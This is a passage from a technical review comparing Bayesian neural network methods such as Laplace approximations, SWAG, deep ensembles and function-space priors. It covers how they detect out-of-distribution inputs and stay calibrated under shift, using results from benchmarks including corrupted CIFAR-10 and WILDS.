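The posterior without curvature beat KFAC in all six columns and had the best or joint best score among the Laplace methods in five. Calibration on familiar images stayed about the same. Zhdanov and colleagues conclude that fitting the Hessian harms OOD detection.

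The size of the effect varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100 far images, removing the curvature raised the AUROC by 3 points compared with KFAC. On ImageNet-200, removing it changed the AUROC by at most 0.06 compared with the GGN and the empirical Fisher, which is less than the variation between seeds. Plain softmax confidence beat every Laplace variant on ImageNet-200.

KFAC's scores on both CIFAR data sets were almost identical to softmax's, perhaps because its posterior was too narrow to change the predictions. If so, the problem was the width chosen in tuning, and the result doesn't show that curvature information is itself harmful. The curvature-free version sets curvature to zero, so the marginal likelihood given earlier always rises as $\lambda$ falls and has no optimum. That version's results may therefore depend on where the optimisation stopped.

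With a constant weight variance, every logit has variance $\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2/\lambda$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector. Under the probit approximation, this is equivalent to a temperature that rises with the length of the feature vector. When the variance is large, the length cancels out, and confidence depends on the angle between the feature vector and each class's weights. The resulting score may be useful for detection, but it no longer measures how well the training data determined the weights.

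### Exact inference may not help

The problems so far could all come from poor approximations of the posterior. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that even the exact posterior can't always be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. A few observations in one place reveal which function is correct, so the uncertainty disappears everywhere, including where there is no data.

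A neural network's prior determines how observations at some inputs affect predictions at others. With a suitable Gaussian prior on its weights, an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. Inference can then be exact, so D'Angelo and Henning could study the prior separately from the effects of approximate inference.

The kernel of a ReLU network without bias terms makes the values at $x$ and $\delta x$ perfectly correlated for any $\delta > 0$. One noise-free observation at $x$ therefore removes all uncertainty along the ray from the origin through $x$. With an RBF kernel, the same observation has almost no effect on uncertainty more than three length-scales away. Both calculations use exact Bayesian inference, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

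D'Angelo and Henning tested several kernels on points from two Gaussian clusters, which they treated as a regression problem to keep inference exact. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low only around the data, but with kernels from common network architectures, uncertainty didn't follow the distribution of the data. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly. Some activation functions do better. For example, a layer of cosine units has a kernel with properties close to those of the RBF kernel.

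They also suggest that good generalisation and good detection can conflict. Suppose a modeller knows that a quantity repeats every year and builds this into the prior. Two years of data then give confident predictions for the next ten, as intended. But the predictions will be just as confident if the pattern changes in year five. With an RBF kernel, the predictions would be uncertain for all ten years, but they would also be inaccurate.

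Under this argument, Bayesian neural networks may still detect unfamiliar inputs, but whether they do depends on the prior over functions, which a standard Gaussian prior over weights sets only indirectly. Tests on scaled noise or gaps in the training data therefore assess the prior and the posterior approximation together.

### Choosing a prior over functions

One response is to choose the prior over functions directly. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, let the user specify a Gaussian process prior and then fit a Laplace posterior to the network. Their training objective replaces weight decay with a penalty on functions that are improbable under the Gaussian process:

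$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(f(C) - \mu(C)\bigr)^\top \Sigma(C, C)^{-1} \bigl(f(C) - \mu(C)\bigr).$$

$C$ is a set of unlabelled inputs called context points, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the prior. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between the outputs at two nearby context points. If the network outputs 4 at both, the penalty is 8.4. If it outputs 4 and −4, the penalty is 160, because a smooth function rarely changes so quickly. With no training data nearby, training pulls both outputs towards zero.

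After training, FSP-Laplace linearises the network and computes the posterior covariance from the curvature of this objective, using a new, larger set of context points. Unlike ordinary Laplace, it needs its own training run. On a toy problem with two interlocking half-moons, its predictions returned to the prior away from the data, while those of ordinary Laplace remained confident.

The choice of context points greatly affected results on images. Cinquin and colleagues drew these points either from random noise or from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and measured how accurately a single uncertainty threshold separated familiar from OOD images.

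| Training data | FSP-Laplace, KMNIST | FSP-Laplace, noise | Ordinary Laplace | MAP network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% | 88.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 79.4% |

FSP-Laplace did about as well as ordinary Laplace when its context points were noise. The large gain came only when they were real images from outside the training set. Cinquin and colleagues recommend context points that cover the inputs a model might meet in use. This is practical when the inputs are a few physical measurements, but much harder when they are photographs, where unexpected inputs are the main concern.

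The benefits were clearest in scientific problems where the user knew something about the function. For atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, a prior with a periodic component reduced the mean squared error to 8.9, from 28.3 for ordinary Laplace with the same periodic input features. However, a plain Gaussian process with the same prior had a much better log-likelihood, despite a mean squared error of 35.7. Cinquin and colleagues attribute this to the neural networks underestimating the noise.

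*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) keeps a Gaussian prior over the weights but separates directions in weight space that barely change the predictions on the training data from those that alter them. It learns a separate variance for each group during training. It can therefore raise uncertainty away from the data without worsening the fit to the training data, whereas a higher prior variance in ordinary Laplace affects both.

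The training data place almost no constraint on the variance of the weights in directions that leave the network's predictions on those data unchanged. The evidence lower bound, VIKING's training objective, then favours the prior's variance there. How much the sampled networks disagree on an unfamiliar input still depends on the prior and on how the architecture turns these weight changes into changes in predictions.

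## How do the methods compare on image benchmarks with controlled shift?

Most of the previous section's claims about corrupted images were inferences from how each posterior is built, and benchmarks with controlled shift can test them. In these benchmarks, researchers alter ordinary test images in a known way and by a known amount but keep the original labels, so they can compare confidence with accuracy at every strength of shift.

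### Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

For rotated MNIST, a network trains on upright handwritten digits and then classifies test digits rotated by increasing angles. For corrupted CIFAR-10, it trains on clean photographs in ten classes and then classifies test photographs altered by noise, blur and other distortions, each at five levels of severity. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of distortion, which gives 80 altered copies of the test set.

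Rotation, unlike blur, can make an image look like a different class, as when an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) rotate the digits by up to 90 degrees and note that they can't always be told apart at the larger angles. Some of the error at those angles therefore comes from the task itself, and a better posterior can't remove it. A calibrated model should still become less confident as the angle grows, because its accuracy falls.

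### Good calibration on familiar images does not carry over

Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for later comparisons. They tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and mean-field variational inference. They also applied dropout and variational inference to the last layer alone. They did not test KFAC-Laplace, SWAG or SV-DKL, so their results are only indirect evidence about these methods.

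Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the shift grew. A low expected calibration error (ECE) on the ordinary test set did not predict a low ECE on corrupted images. Temperature scaling was the clearest example, as it was well calibrated on clean and mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but its ECE rose sharply with stronger corruption. Ensembles had the lowest ECE at the stronger corruption levels on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

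Two results suggest that ensembles do better because they average independently trained networks, not because they have more weights. An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network. But when Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks, the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. Five networks also gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of 50.

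The two last-layer methods did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Last-layer Laplace may also do worse, because it too leaves the features fixed when it predicts. But it won't necessarily fail in the same way, because it gets its covariance from the curvature after training, while these two methods change the training.

The methods ranked quite differently on MNIST. Variational inference over all the weights had the lowest accuracy on upright digits but the best Brier score under strong shift. Its high-confidence predictions on rotated digits were also the most accurate, which matters if a system accepts such predictions without review. But it was hard to get working on ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that the ranking on MNIST does not reflect the ranking on other data sets, so good results on rotated digits are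 weak evidence that a method will do well on photographs.

Methods can also rank differently on calibration under corruption and on uncertainty on images from a different dataset, so one score cannot measure both. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on images of house numbers, but ensembles and dropout were better calibrated on strongly corrupted images.

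Similar problems appeared outside image classification. Ovadia and colleagues also tested ad-click prediction, where they simulated shift by replacing categorical inputs with random values. Temperature scaling then had a worse Brier score than no scaling. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook them when more than 60% of the values were random. On a text task, the last-layer methods again did worse than the ordinary network, with more confident mistakes.

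### A Gaussian process on the last layer

Ovadia and colleagues tested a last-layer variational Gaussian process, the closest method to SV-DKL in this benchmark. They used a separate process for each class, with 100 inducing points, and drew 250 samples of the logits for each prediction. They set learning rates for both the network and the kernel, which suggests joint training, as in SV-DKL. The model lacked SV-DKL's grid and the matrix SV-DKL uses to mix the processes.

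It did no better than last-layer dropout or last-layer variational inference, both of which did worse than the ordinary network on shifted images. Feature collapse could be the cause, as in van Amersfoort and colleagues' test of SV-DKL on house numbers.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because Ovadia and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings by validation accuracy but tuned the other methods by validation log-likelihood, which also rewards accurate probabilities. The Gaussian process might have been better calibrated with different settings. They also report that scalable Gaussian processes were difficult to train on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

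The result is weak evidence about DUE and SNGP, which try to prevent feature collapse. SNGP's low ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images doesn't show how the method behaves under shift either, because good calibration on clean images can disappear under corruption.

### SWAG against KFAC-Laplace on familiar images

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with KFAC-Laplace on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three network designs and running each experiment three times. Both methods averaged the predictions of 30 sampled networks. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), ECE and accuracy below are for unshifted test images.

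| Data and network | NLL, KFAC-Laplace | NLL, SWAG | ECE, KFAC-Laplace | ECE, SWAG | Accuracy, KFAC-Laplace | Accuracy, SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 0.147 | 0.123 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.192 | 0.948 | 0.078 | 0.040 | 72.4% | 74.8% |
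| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 0.788 | 0.660 | 0.016 | 0.059 | 78.5% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.769 | 0.608 | 0.038 | 0.011 | 80.9% | 82.2% |

SWAG had a lower NLL than KFAC-Laplace in all six comparisons, but each method had the lower ECE in three. KFAC-Laplace had its largest ECE advantage on CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-164, where its ECE was about a quarter of SWAG's. SWAG was also more accurate in every comparison, and NLL depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so SWAG's lower NLL does not show that its confidence was more reliable.

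Much of SWAG's advantage probably comes from its centre, the stochastic weight averaging (SWA) solution. KFAC-Laplace appears to use the ordinary network from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), since the two have almost the same accuracy on PreResNet-164. The NLL on CIFAR-100 shows how much the centre matters:

| Network | Ordinary SGD network | KFAC-Laplace | SWA network | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
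| VGG-16 | 1.731 | 1.192 | 1.278 | 0.948 |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.947 | 0.788 | 0.737 | 0.660 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.796 | 0.769 | 0.668 | 0.608 |

With PreResNet-164 and the Wide ResNet, the SWA network alone, which has no posterior, had a lower NLL than KFAC-Laplace. This was also true on CIFAR-10. In five of the six comparisons, KFAC-Laplace reduced the NLL of its starting network by more than SWAG reduced that of its own. This does not prove that KFAC-Laplace has the better covariance, because a network with a higher NLL has more room to improve. A fair test would place both covariances around the same weights.

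Temperature scaling also performs almost as well as SWAG on familiar images. When Maddox and colleagues applied it to the SWA network, SWAG had the lower NLL in five of six comparisons, mostly by small margins, and each method again had the lower ECE in three. On ImageNet with a DenseNet-161, SWAG had an NLL of 0.830 and an ECE of 0.020, compared with 0.836 and 0.019 for the scaled SWA network. Scaling needs labelled validation images to choose the temperature, whereas SWAG can use every labelled image for training if its learning rate is already fixed.

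### One SWAG posterior or several networks

For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues also compared SWAG with deep ensembles:

| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 1 | 0.660 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 3 | 0.692 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 5 | 0.648 |
| Ensemble of SWAG posteriors | 3 | 0.618 |

The three-network ensemble was 82.1% accurate, about two percentage points higher than SWAG, but its NLL was worse, so it must have given the correct class a lower probability than SWAG did on at least some images. Maddox and colleagues describe SWAG as much better calibrated than this ensemble, though SWAG's ECE of 0.059 was its worst in the six comparisons with KFAC-Laplace.

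The ensemble of SWAG posteriors is essentially MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed later. With three training runs it beat five ordinary networks, so sampling within a basin and training in several basins both helped. But all these scores are for clean CIFAR-100 images, so they don't measure the benefit of combining the two under corruption.

Maddox and colleagues also tested whether the Gaussian itself is useful by comparing SWAG with an average of the predictions of the SGD snapshots used to fit it. On VGG-16, the snapshot average had a lower NLL than SWAG on both data sets. On the two larger networks, SWAG had the lower NLL, with 0.608 against 0.766 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The Gaussian therefore did more than summarize the snapshots, at least for the larger networks.

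### SWAG on STL-10 and on unseen classes

The clearest evidence for SWAG under shift comes from STL-10, a data set with almost the same classes as CIFAR-10 but different photographs. Maddox and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10 without further training. Their tables include no KFAC-Laplace results for this test. The ECE was:

| Method | VGG-16 | PreResNet-164 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
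| Ordinary SGD network | 0.215 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| SWA network | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.141 |
| SWA network with temperature scaling | 0.209 | 0.165 | 0.137 |
| SWAG | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.102 |

SWAG's ECE was 28% to 36% lower than the SWA network's, while their accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point. Both use the same average weights, so the improvement comes from sampling around them. Temperature scaling had nearly matched SWAG on familiar images but barely helped here, which agrees with the results of Ovadia and colleagues.

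Even so, SWAG was badly calibrated on STL-10. With the Wide ResNet, its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose more than tenfold, from 0.009 on CIFAR-10 to 0.102 on STL-10.

The STL-10 test also mixes two kinds of shift. STL-10 contains monkeys, which CIFAR-10 does not, and Maddox and colleagues included them when computing accuracy. The network never learned a monkey class, so its confidence should be low on monkeys and should match its accuracy on the other nine classes. A method that became less confident only on monkeys would improve its ECE without being better calibrated on the other classes.

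In a separate test, Maddox and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. They binned the entropies of its predictions and used a symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the distributions for familiar and unseen classes. Higher values mean better separation.

| Method | Divergence |
|---|---|
| SWAG | 3.31 |
| Ordinary SGD network | 3.14 |
| Dropout | 3.04 |
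| SGD network with temperature scaling | 2.98 |
| SWAG with a diagonal covariance | 2.27 |
| SWA network | 1.68 |

SWAG did much better than the SWA network at its centre, and the correlations between weights mattered, since the diagonal version did much worse. But SWAG's divergence was only 0.17 better than the ordinary network's, and this measure is very sensitive to nearly empty bins. Maddox and colleagues smoothed the bins by only 0.0000001 to avoid division by zero, so a bin that holds 1.4% of the images from the unseen classes and none from the familiar ones adds about 0.17 to the divergence by itself. SWAG's small lead is therefore weak evidence. This test did not include KFAC-Laplace either.

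### Laplace against SWAG on unfamiliar images

Daxberger and colleagues reached a different view of the two methods. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their default Laplace method uses the last layer, Kronecker factors and the probit approximation. They also tested the variant they had selected as the most robust to shift of the many they compared. It keeps the last layer and the probit approximation but uses the full empirical Fisher matrix for the curvature.

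The table shows the average confidence on three sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images for each dataset, and the AUROC for separating them from in-distribution test images. The OOD sets were letters, clothing and Japanese characters for MNIST, and house numbers, scenes and CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, confidence | MNIST, AUROC | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
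|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 75.0% | 96.5 | 76.1% | 92.1 |
| SWAG | 75.8% | 96.5 | 68.1% | 91.3 |
| Default Laplace | 67.5% | 96.2 | 69.0% | 92.2 |
| Robust Laplace variant | 56.1% | 96.4 | 55.7% | 92.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.7% | 97.5 | 65.4% | 94.0 |

On CIFAR-10, SWAG and default Laplace lowered confidence by similar amounts, but neither clearly improved out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Default Laplace's AUROC was 0.1 points above the MAP network's, and SWAG's was 0.8 points below it. The deep ensemble had the best AUROC in both settings. Variational inference lowered average confidence on the CIFAR-10 OOD sets to 58.8%, well below the ensemble's, yet had the worst AUROC at 88.7.

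The gap between the methods also varies by OOD set, which the averages don't show. On house numbers, the methods were indistinguishable, with an AUROC of 91.8 for the MAP network, 91.6 for SWAG and 92.0 for default Laplace, and reported variation between runs of more than one point for each. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images most closely and were the hardest to detect, SWAG scored 88.2 compared with 90.1 for both the MAP network and default Laplace, and scores varied much less between runs.

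On MNIST, SWAG was at least as confident as the MAP network. In the SWAG row of the detailed table, the figures for letters and clothing appear to be swapped. If so, SWAG was slightly more confident than the MAP network on all three sets. This could be because SWAG gives little variance to weights that barely moved in training, but a learning rate that made the Gaussian too narrow would have the same effect.

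### What happened as the shift increased

Daxberger and colleagues measured NLL and ECE on rotated MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10. On shifted images, every Bayesian method improved significantly on the MAP network. Default Laplace was competitive with the other methods, including deep ensembles, and its robust variant had the best results overall.

On unshifted images, default Laplace had the lowest ECE and kept the MAP network's accuracy, while the robust variant was slightly less well calibrated. Both variants use the same trained network and prediction rule, so the difference comes from the curvature matrix and the resulting posterior width. A wider posterior reduces confidence on clean images too.

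Suppose a network has 95% confidence and 95% accuracy on clean images, but 85% confidence and 70% accuracy on corrupted ones. If averaging lowers confidence by 5 percentage points on clean images and 15 on corrupted ones, the network becomes calibrated on corrupted images but underconfident on clean ones, with 90% confidence and 95% accuracy. A single posterior width can calibrate both only if disagreement among networks sampled from the posterior grows with shift by exactly the right amount.

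The choice of the robust variant also needs some caution, because Daxberger and colleagues compared their Laplace variants on the same OOD sets as in the table above (house numbers, scenes and CIFAR-100 photographs). Picking the best of many variants on a test set tends to exaggerate its advantage. The robust variant led default Laplace by only 0.2 in AUROC on CIFAR-10, so even a small selection effect could account for that lead. The drop in confidence is too large for selection to explain.

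### How much do the Kronecker factors matter?

In a smaller experiment, Daxberger and colleagues isolated the effect of the Kronecker factors within the Laplace method. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, tuning the prior precision by marginal likelihood during training. They then compared three forms of the curvature matrix, using 100 Monte Carlo samples per prediction.

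| Curvature | Log-likelihood on familiar images | Accuracy | AUROC on OOD images | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | −0.302 | 89.4% | 0.832 | 29.5 s |
| Kronecker factors | −0.282 | 89.9% | 0.836 | 30.6 s |
| Full Gauss-Newton | −0.285 | 89.8% | 0.876 | 62.8 s |

On in-distribution images, Kronecker-factored Laplace did as well as Laplace with the full matrix. On out-of-distribution images (digits, letters and Japanese characters), its AUROC was 0.04 lower than the full-matrix version's and barely higher than the diagonal version's. The 0.04 gap is about ten times the reported standard error, although there were only three runs.

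Here too, testing on familiar data misses a weakness that appears under shift. A KFAC posterior can predict well near the training data but have the wrong variance in directions that show up only with unfamiliar images. The network was small and the data simple, so the size of the loss may differ for other networks and datasets.

### Why the two papers favour different methods

Maddox and colleagues present SWAG as the best method overall, while Daxberger and colleagues favour Laplace. They implemented both methods differently and also measured different things:

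| Choice | Maddox and colleagues | Daxberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the Laplace posterior | All, following Ritter and colleagues | Last only |
| Laplace prediction | 30 sampled networks | Probit approximation |
| Width of the Laplace posterior | Tuned on validation images | Tuned by marginal likelihood |
| SWAG snapshots | About 140 | 40 |
| SWAG learning rate | Same as in earlier SWA experiments | Grid search with a threshold on mean confidence |
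| Tests that include both methods | Familiar images | Familiar, shifted and OOD images |

The prediction rule can greatly affect KFAC-Laplace's accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Immer and colleagues, accuracy collapsed when they sampled whole networks from the posterior, and linearised prediction restored it. Maddox and colleagues also sampled whole networks, but their KFAC-Laplace accuracy was always within one percentage point of the ordinary network's.

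Tuning is the likely reason. The scale of the posterior was chosen on validation images for each network and data set, and networks sampled from too wide a posterior do badly on those images. The chosen posterior was therefore probably narrow in many directions. Such a posterior predicts well on familiar images but can't lower confidence much on unfamiliar ones.

Last-layer Laplace avoids this conflict because its logits are already linear in the uncertain weights. The version of Laplace that Daxberger and colleagues tested was therefore easier to tune, so their results do not show that KFAC-Laplace over all layers would have matched SWAG in the earlier experiments.

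The SWAG settings also differed. The later study's threshold on mean confidence probably limited the learning rate, and therefore the width of the posterior. Neither paper varied these choices one at a time across both methods, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

The disagreement is also smaller than the papers' conclusions suggest. SWAG had better NLL on familiar images in the first paper, while last-layer Laplace was at least as good as SWAG on shifted and OOD images in the second, with far less computation. These results are compatible because a method that does better on familiar images may not do better on shifted ones.

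### A newer comparison with much weaker scores

Reichlin and colleagues tested SWAG and several Laplace methods as baselines for their own method, MetricBNN. MetricBNN starts from a trained network, then repeatedly moves the weights slightly in a random direction and uses gradient descent to lower the training loss again. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, then learns to generate new weights similar to those visited. The resulting posterior can follow curved regions of low loss that a Gaussian fits poorly.

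The scores below are for in-distribution test images. The MNIST scores come from a small convolutional network, and the CIFAR-10 scores come from a ResNet-18 with a posterior over its last two layers.

| Method | MNIST, NLL | MNIST, ECE | CIFAR-10, NLL | CIFAR-10, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace with Gauss-Newton curvature | 2.42 | 0.048 | 2.29 | 0.046 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.96 | 0.294 | 1.93 | 0.355 |
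| SWAG | 0.24 | 0.135 | 1.97 | 0.035 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.17 | 0.105 | 1.55 | 0.089 |
| MetricBNN | 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.70 | 0.093 |

The Laplace posterior with Gauss-Newton curvature had a worse NLL than uniform guessing (2.30) on MNIST and about the same NLL as uniform guessing on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was still low, because a model with about 10% confidence and 10% accuracy is calibrated. SWAG had the lowest ECE of all the methods on CIFAR-10, possibly for a similar reason, since its NLL of 1.97 is also close to that of uniform guessing.

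These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier studies. Maddox and colleagues reported an NLL between 0.11 and 0.20 for SWAG on CIFAR-10, at most about a tenth of the value here. The deep ensemble's NLL of 1.55 is also very high, and because an ensemble doesn't use a posterior approximation, the trained networks themselves may have been poor. Reichlin and colleagues acknowledge that Laplace methods are sensitive to network size and the quality of the trained solution, and say this could explain why their Laplace scores are lower than those in other studies.

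Linearisation again helped the Laplace method, particularly on MNIST, where the NLL fell from 2.42 to 0.96. But it also raised the ECE sharply, to 0.294. The linearised predictions were accurate enough to be useful, which exposed errors in confidence that the near-uniform predictions without linearisation had hidden.

Reichlin and colleagues also tested rotated MNIST and 15 types of corruption on CIFAR-10. They describe MetricBNN's log-likelihood as competitive for rotations up to 30 degrees and for some of the corruptions. These tests are more useful for judging MetricBNN than for choosing between SWAG and Laplace, because the baselines already predict poorly on clean images, and we can't infer from them how properly tuned versions respond to shift.

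### Why a ranking across papers would mislead

None of these four studies tests KFAC-Laplace, SWAG and SV-DKL together, and combining their tables into one ranking would be risky. For example, Daxberger and colleagues justify leaving out dropout and VOGN, a form of variational inference, by citing another paper in which these methods separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with AUROCs of 81.9 and 80.0. They compare these results with 91.9 for last-layer Laplace on their own network, so the gap may partly reflect a difference between networks.

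Almost all of the ten-point difference comes from the trained network and the test setup. Their MAP network, which has no posterior, already scored 91.8, and Laplace accounts for only about 0.1 points of the gap. Within a study, SWAG and Laplace often differ by only one or two points, far less than a change of network can produce. Deep kernels are the hardest to compare, because the only one in these four studies is the last-layer Gaussian process of Ovadia and colleagues, and their benchmark includes neither SWAG nor Laplace.

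## Do the results hold on natural shifts and small data sets?

The results only partly hold. On natural shifts in images and recordings, deep ensembles mostly still outperformed methods that sample around one trained network. SWAG helped on some tasks and had almost no effect on others. Last-layer Laplace greatly reduced overconfidence on one task, changed almost nothing on two others and lowered accuracy on two more. With small training sets, even the ranking of the methods is unstable.

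### Why a new site is harder than added noise

An artificial corruption changes one thing by a known amount, whereas a new hospital may differ in its scanners, its patients and how its staff label scans, all at once. If calibration fails there, it is hard to tell which difference caused the failure.

Some of these changes also can't be detected from a single input. Suppose a certain kind of scan means an 80% chance of disease at a hospital where half the patients are ill. At a clinic where only 10% are ill, the same scan means a chance of about 31%. Because the scan looks like those in the training data, nothing about it would make networks sampled from a posterior disagree, and its features lie close to the training data. KFAC-Laplace, SWAG and deep kernels would all still predict 80%.

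### WILDS and signed calibration error

WILDS is a collection of ten data sets with shifts that arose in real applications. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, ran a broad set of Bayesian methods on six of them:

| Task | What the network predicts | Shift in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area, from a satellite image | Countries left out of training |
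| iWildCam | One of 182 animal species, from a camera-trap photograph | New camera locations |
| FMoW | One of 62 types of building or land use, from a satellite image | Different years |
| RxRx1 | One of 1,139 genetic treatments, from an image of cells | New experimental batches |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Scored on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy |
| Amazon | Star rating of a product review | New reviewers |

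The study trained the PovertyMap networks from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained networks for the other five tasks. Its Laplace posterior covered only the last layer and used Kronecker factors on every WILDS task except CivilComments. The Kronecker version often diverged there, so the study used a diagonal version instead. Most predictions averaged ten samples. The study did not test temperature scaling, so it can't show whether any method beats that simpler remedy.

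Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) is the same for a model that is too confident and one that is not confident enough. Seligmann and colleagues therefore removed the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr).$$

A negative signed error means that the model is mostly overconfident, and a positive one that it is mostly underconfident. The signed error equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, whatever the choice of bins, so overconfidence in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others. If half the predictions have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.7, the signed error is zero but the ECE is 0.10. Seligmann and colleagues found that the two measures were nearly always almost equal in size, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident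 at almost all confidence levels.

For regression, they used intervals instead of bins. At each of ten confidence levels, they measured the fraction of true values that fell inside the model's interval and subtracted the confidence level from it. They then averaged the ten differences. If a 90% interval contains 25% of the true values, for example, the difference is −0.65.

### Wealth from satellite images

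On PovertyMap, neither SWAG nor last-layer Laplace reduced the MAP network's overconfidence. The table shows the signed error on familiar and shifted images, and the average log-likelihood (higher is better) on shifted images.

| Method | Signed error, familiar | Signed error, shifted | Log-likelihood, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | −0.348 | −0.382 | −11.9 |
| SWAG | −0.355 | −0.386 | −12.6 |
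| Last-layer Laplace | −0.357 | −0.387 | −12.6 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.228 | −0.283 | −6.1 |
| MultiSWAG | −0.223 | −0.280 | −6.0 |
| Ensemble of Laplace posteriors | −0.206 | −0.265 | −5.6 |

The three ensembles did much better than the single-basin methods, and adding a posterior around each member made only a small further difference. All the methods were more overconfident on shifted images than on familiar ones.

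However, most of the overconfidence in this test comes from a setting that all the methods share. Seligmann and colleagues fixed the noise's standard deviation at 0.1, the value the MAP network learned during training. The MAP network's mean squared error on shifted images was 0.267, so its typical error was about 0.52, five times the assumed noise. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, this mismatch alone gives a signed error of about −0.38, which matches the MAP, SWAG and Laplace rows. SWAG and Laplace evidently added almost no variance.

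The MAP network's typical error on familiar images was 0.42. Setting its noise level to that value would have been a simpler correction and would have helped more than any method in the table. Calculations from the published squared errors show that it would raise the network's log-likelihood on shifted images from −11.9 to about −0.8. The ensembles do have a real advantage on this task, but part of it comes from disagreement between networks compensating for a badly chosen noise level.

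### Where single-basin methods helped

SWAG and last-layer Laplace both improved calibration on iWildCam. These are the results for photographs from new camera locations:

| Method | Accuracy | Signed ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 70.8% | −0.140 | 1.51 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | −0.117 | 1.32 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4% | −0.052 | 1.57 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | −0.015 | 1.07 |
| MultiSWAG | 76.2% | −0.033 | 1.01 |
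| Ensemble of Laplace posteriors | 73.9% | +0.046 | 1.20 |

Last-layer Laplace removed more than half of the MAP network's overconfidence but did not improve its negative log-likelihood (NLL). SWAG removed less of the overconfidence but also made the network more accurate. Combining Laplace with an ensemble produced underconfidence. Seligmann and colleagues describe a general tendency for ensembling to lower a Bayesian method's confidence, which improves calibration only if confidence was too high.

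The shift also hurt calibration on iWildCam. Between familiar and new locations, the size of the signed error rose from 0.104 to 0.140 for the MAP network, from 0.087 to 0.117 for SWAG and from 0.026 to 0.052 for Laplace. The same comparison isn't possible for the deep ensemble or MultiSWAG because their published scores for familiar locations are almost identical to those for new ones, which suggests that the paper repeats the shifted results by mistake.

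On FMoW, SWAG helped only slightly. In the region of the world with the lowest accuracy, the signed error was −0.526 for the MAP network, −0.500 for SWAG and −0.271 for the deep ensemble. The learning rate may explain SWAG's small effect. Seligmann and colleagues used the same schedule for SWAG as for ordinary training, which on FMoW cut the rate by 4% per epoch for 50 epochs, to 13% of its starting value. This probably made SWAG's Gaussian narrow. In the same study, SWAG worked much better on CIFAR-10 photographs with the strongest corruption, where its ECE was 0.018, compared with 0.217 for the MAP network.

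### When Laplace made predictions worse

On FMoW, last-layer Laplace lowered accuracy in the worst region from 31% to 21% and worsened the signed error from −0.526 to −0.590. It also lowered accuracy on RxRx1. Seligmann and colleagues suspect a basic failure of the approximation, because using 1,000 samples instead of ten raised accuracy on FMoW only to 24%.

The approximation alone is unlikely to explain this result. The signed error is accuracy minus confidence, so Laplace's average confidence in that region was about 0.80. Exact averaging over a Gaussian centred on the MAP network can give a class more than half the probability only if the MAP network also predicts that class. Laplace should therefore have changed the predicted class only on the minority of images where its confidence was at most one half. A difference between the trained networks, or an error in the implementation, may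 have contributed.
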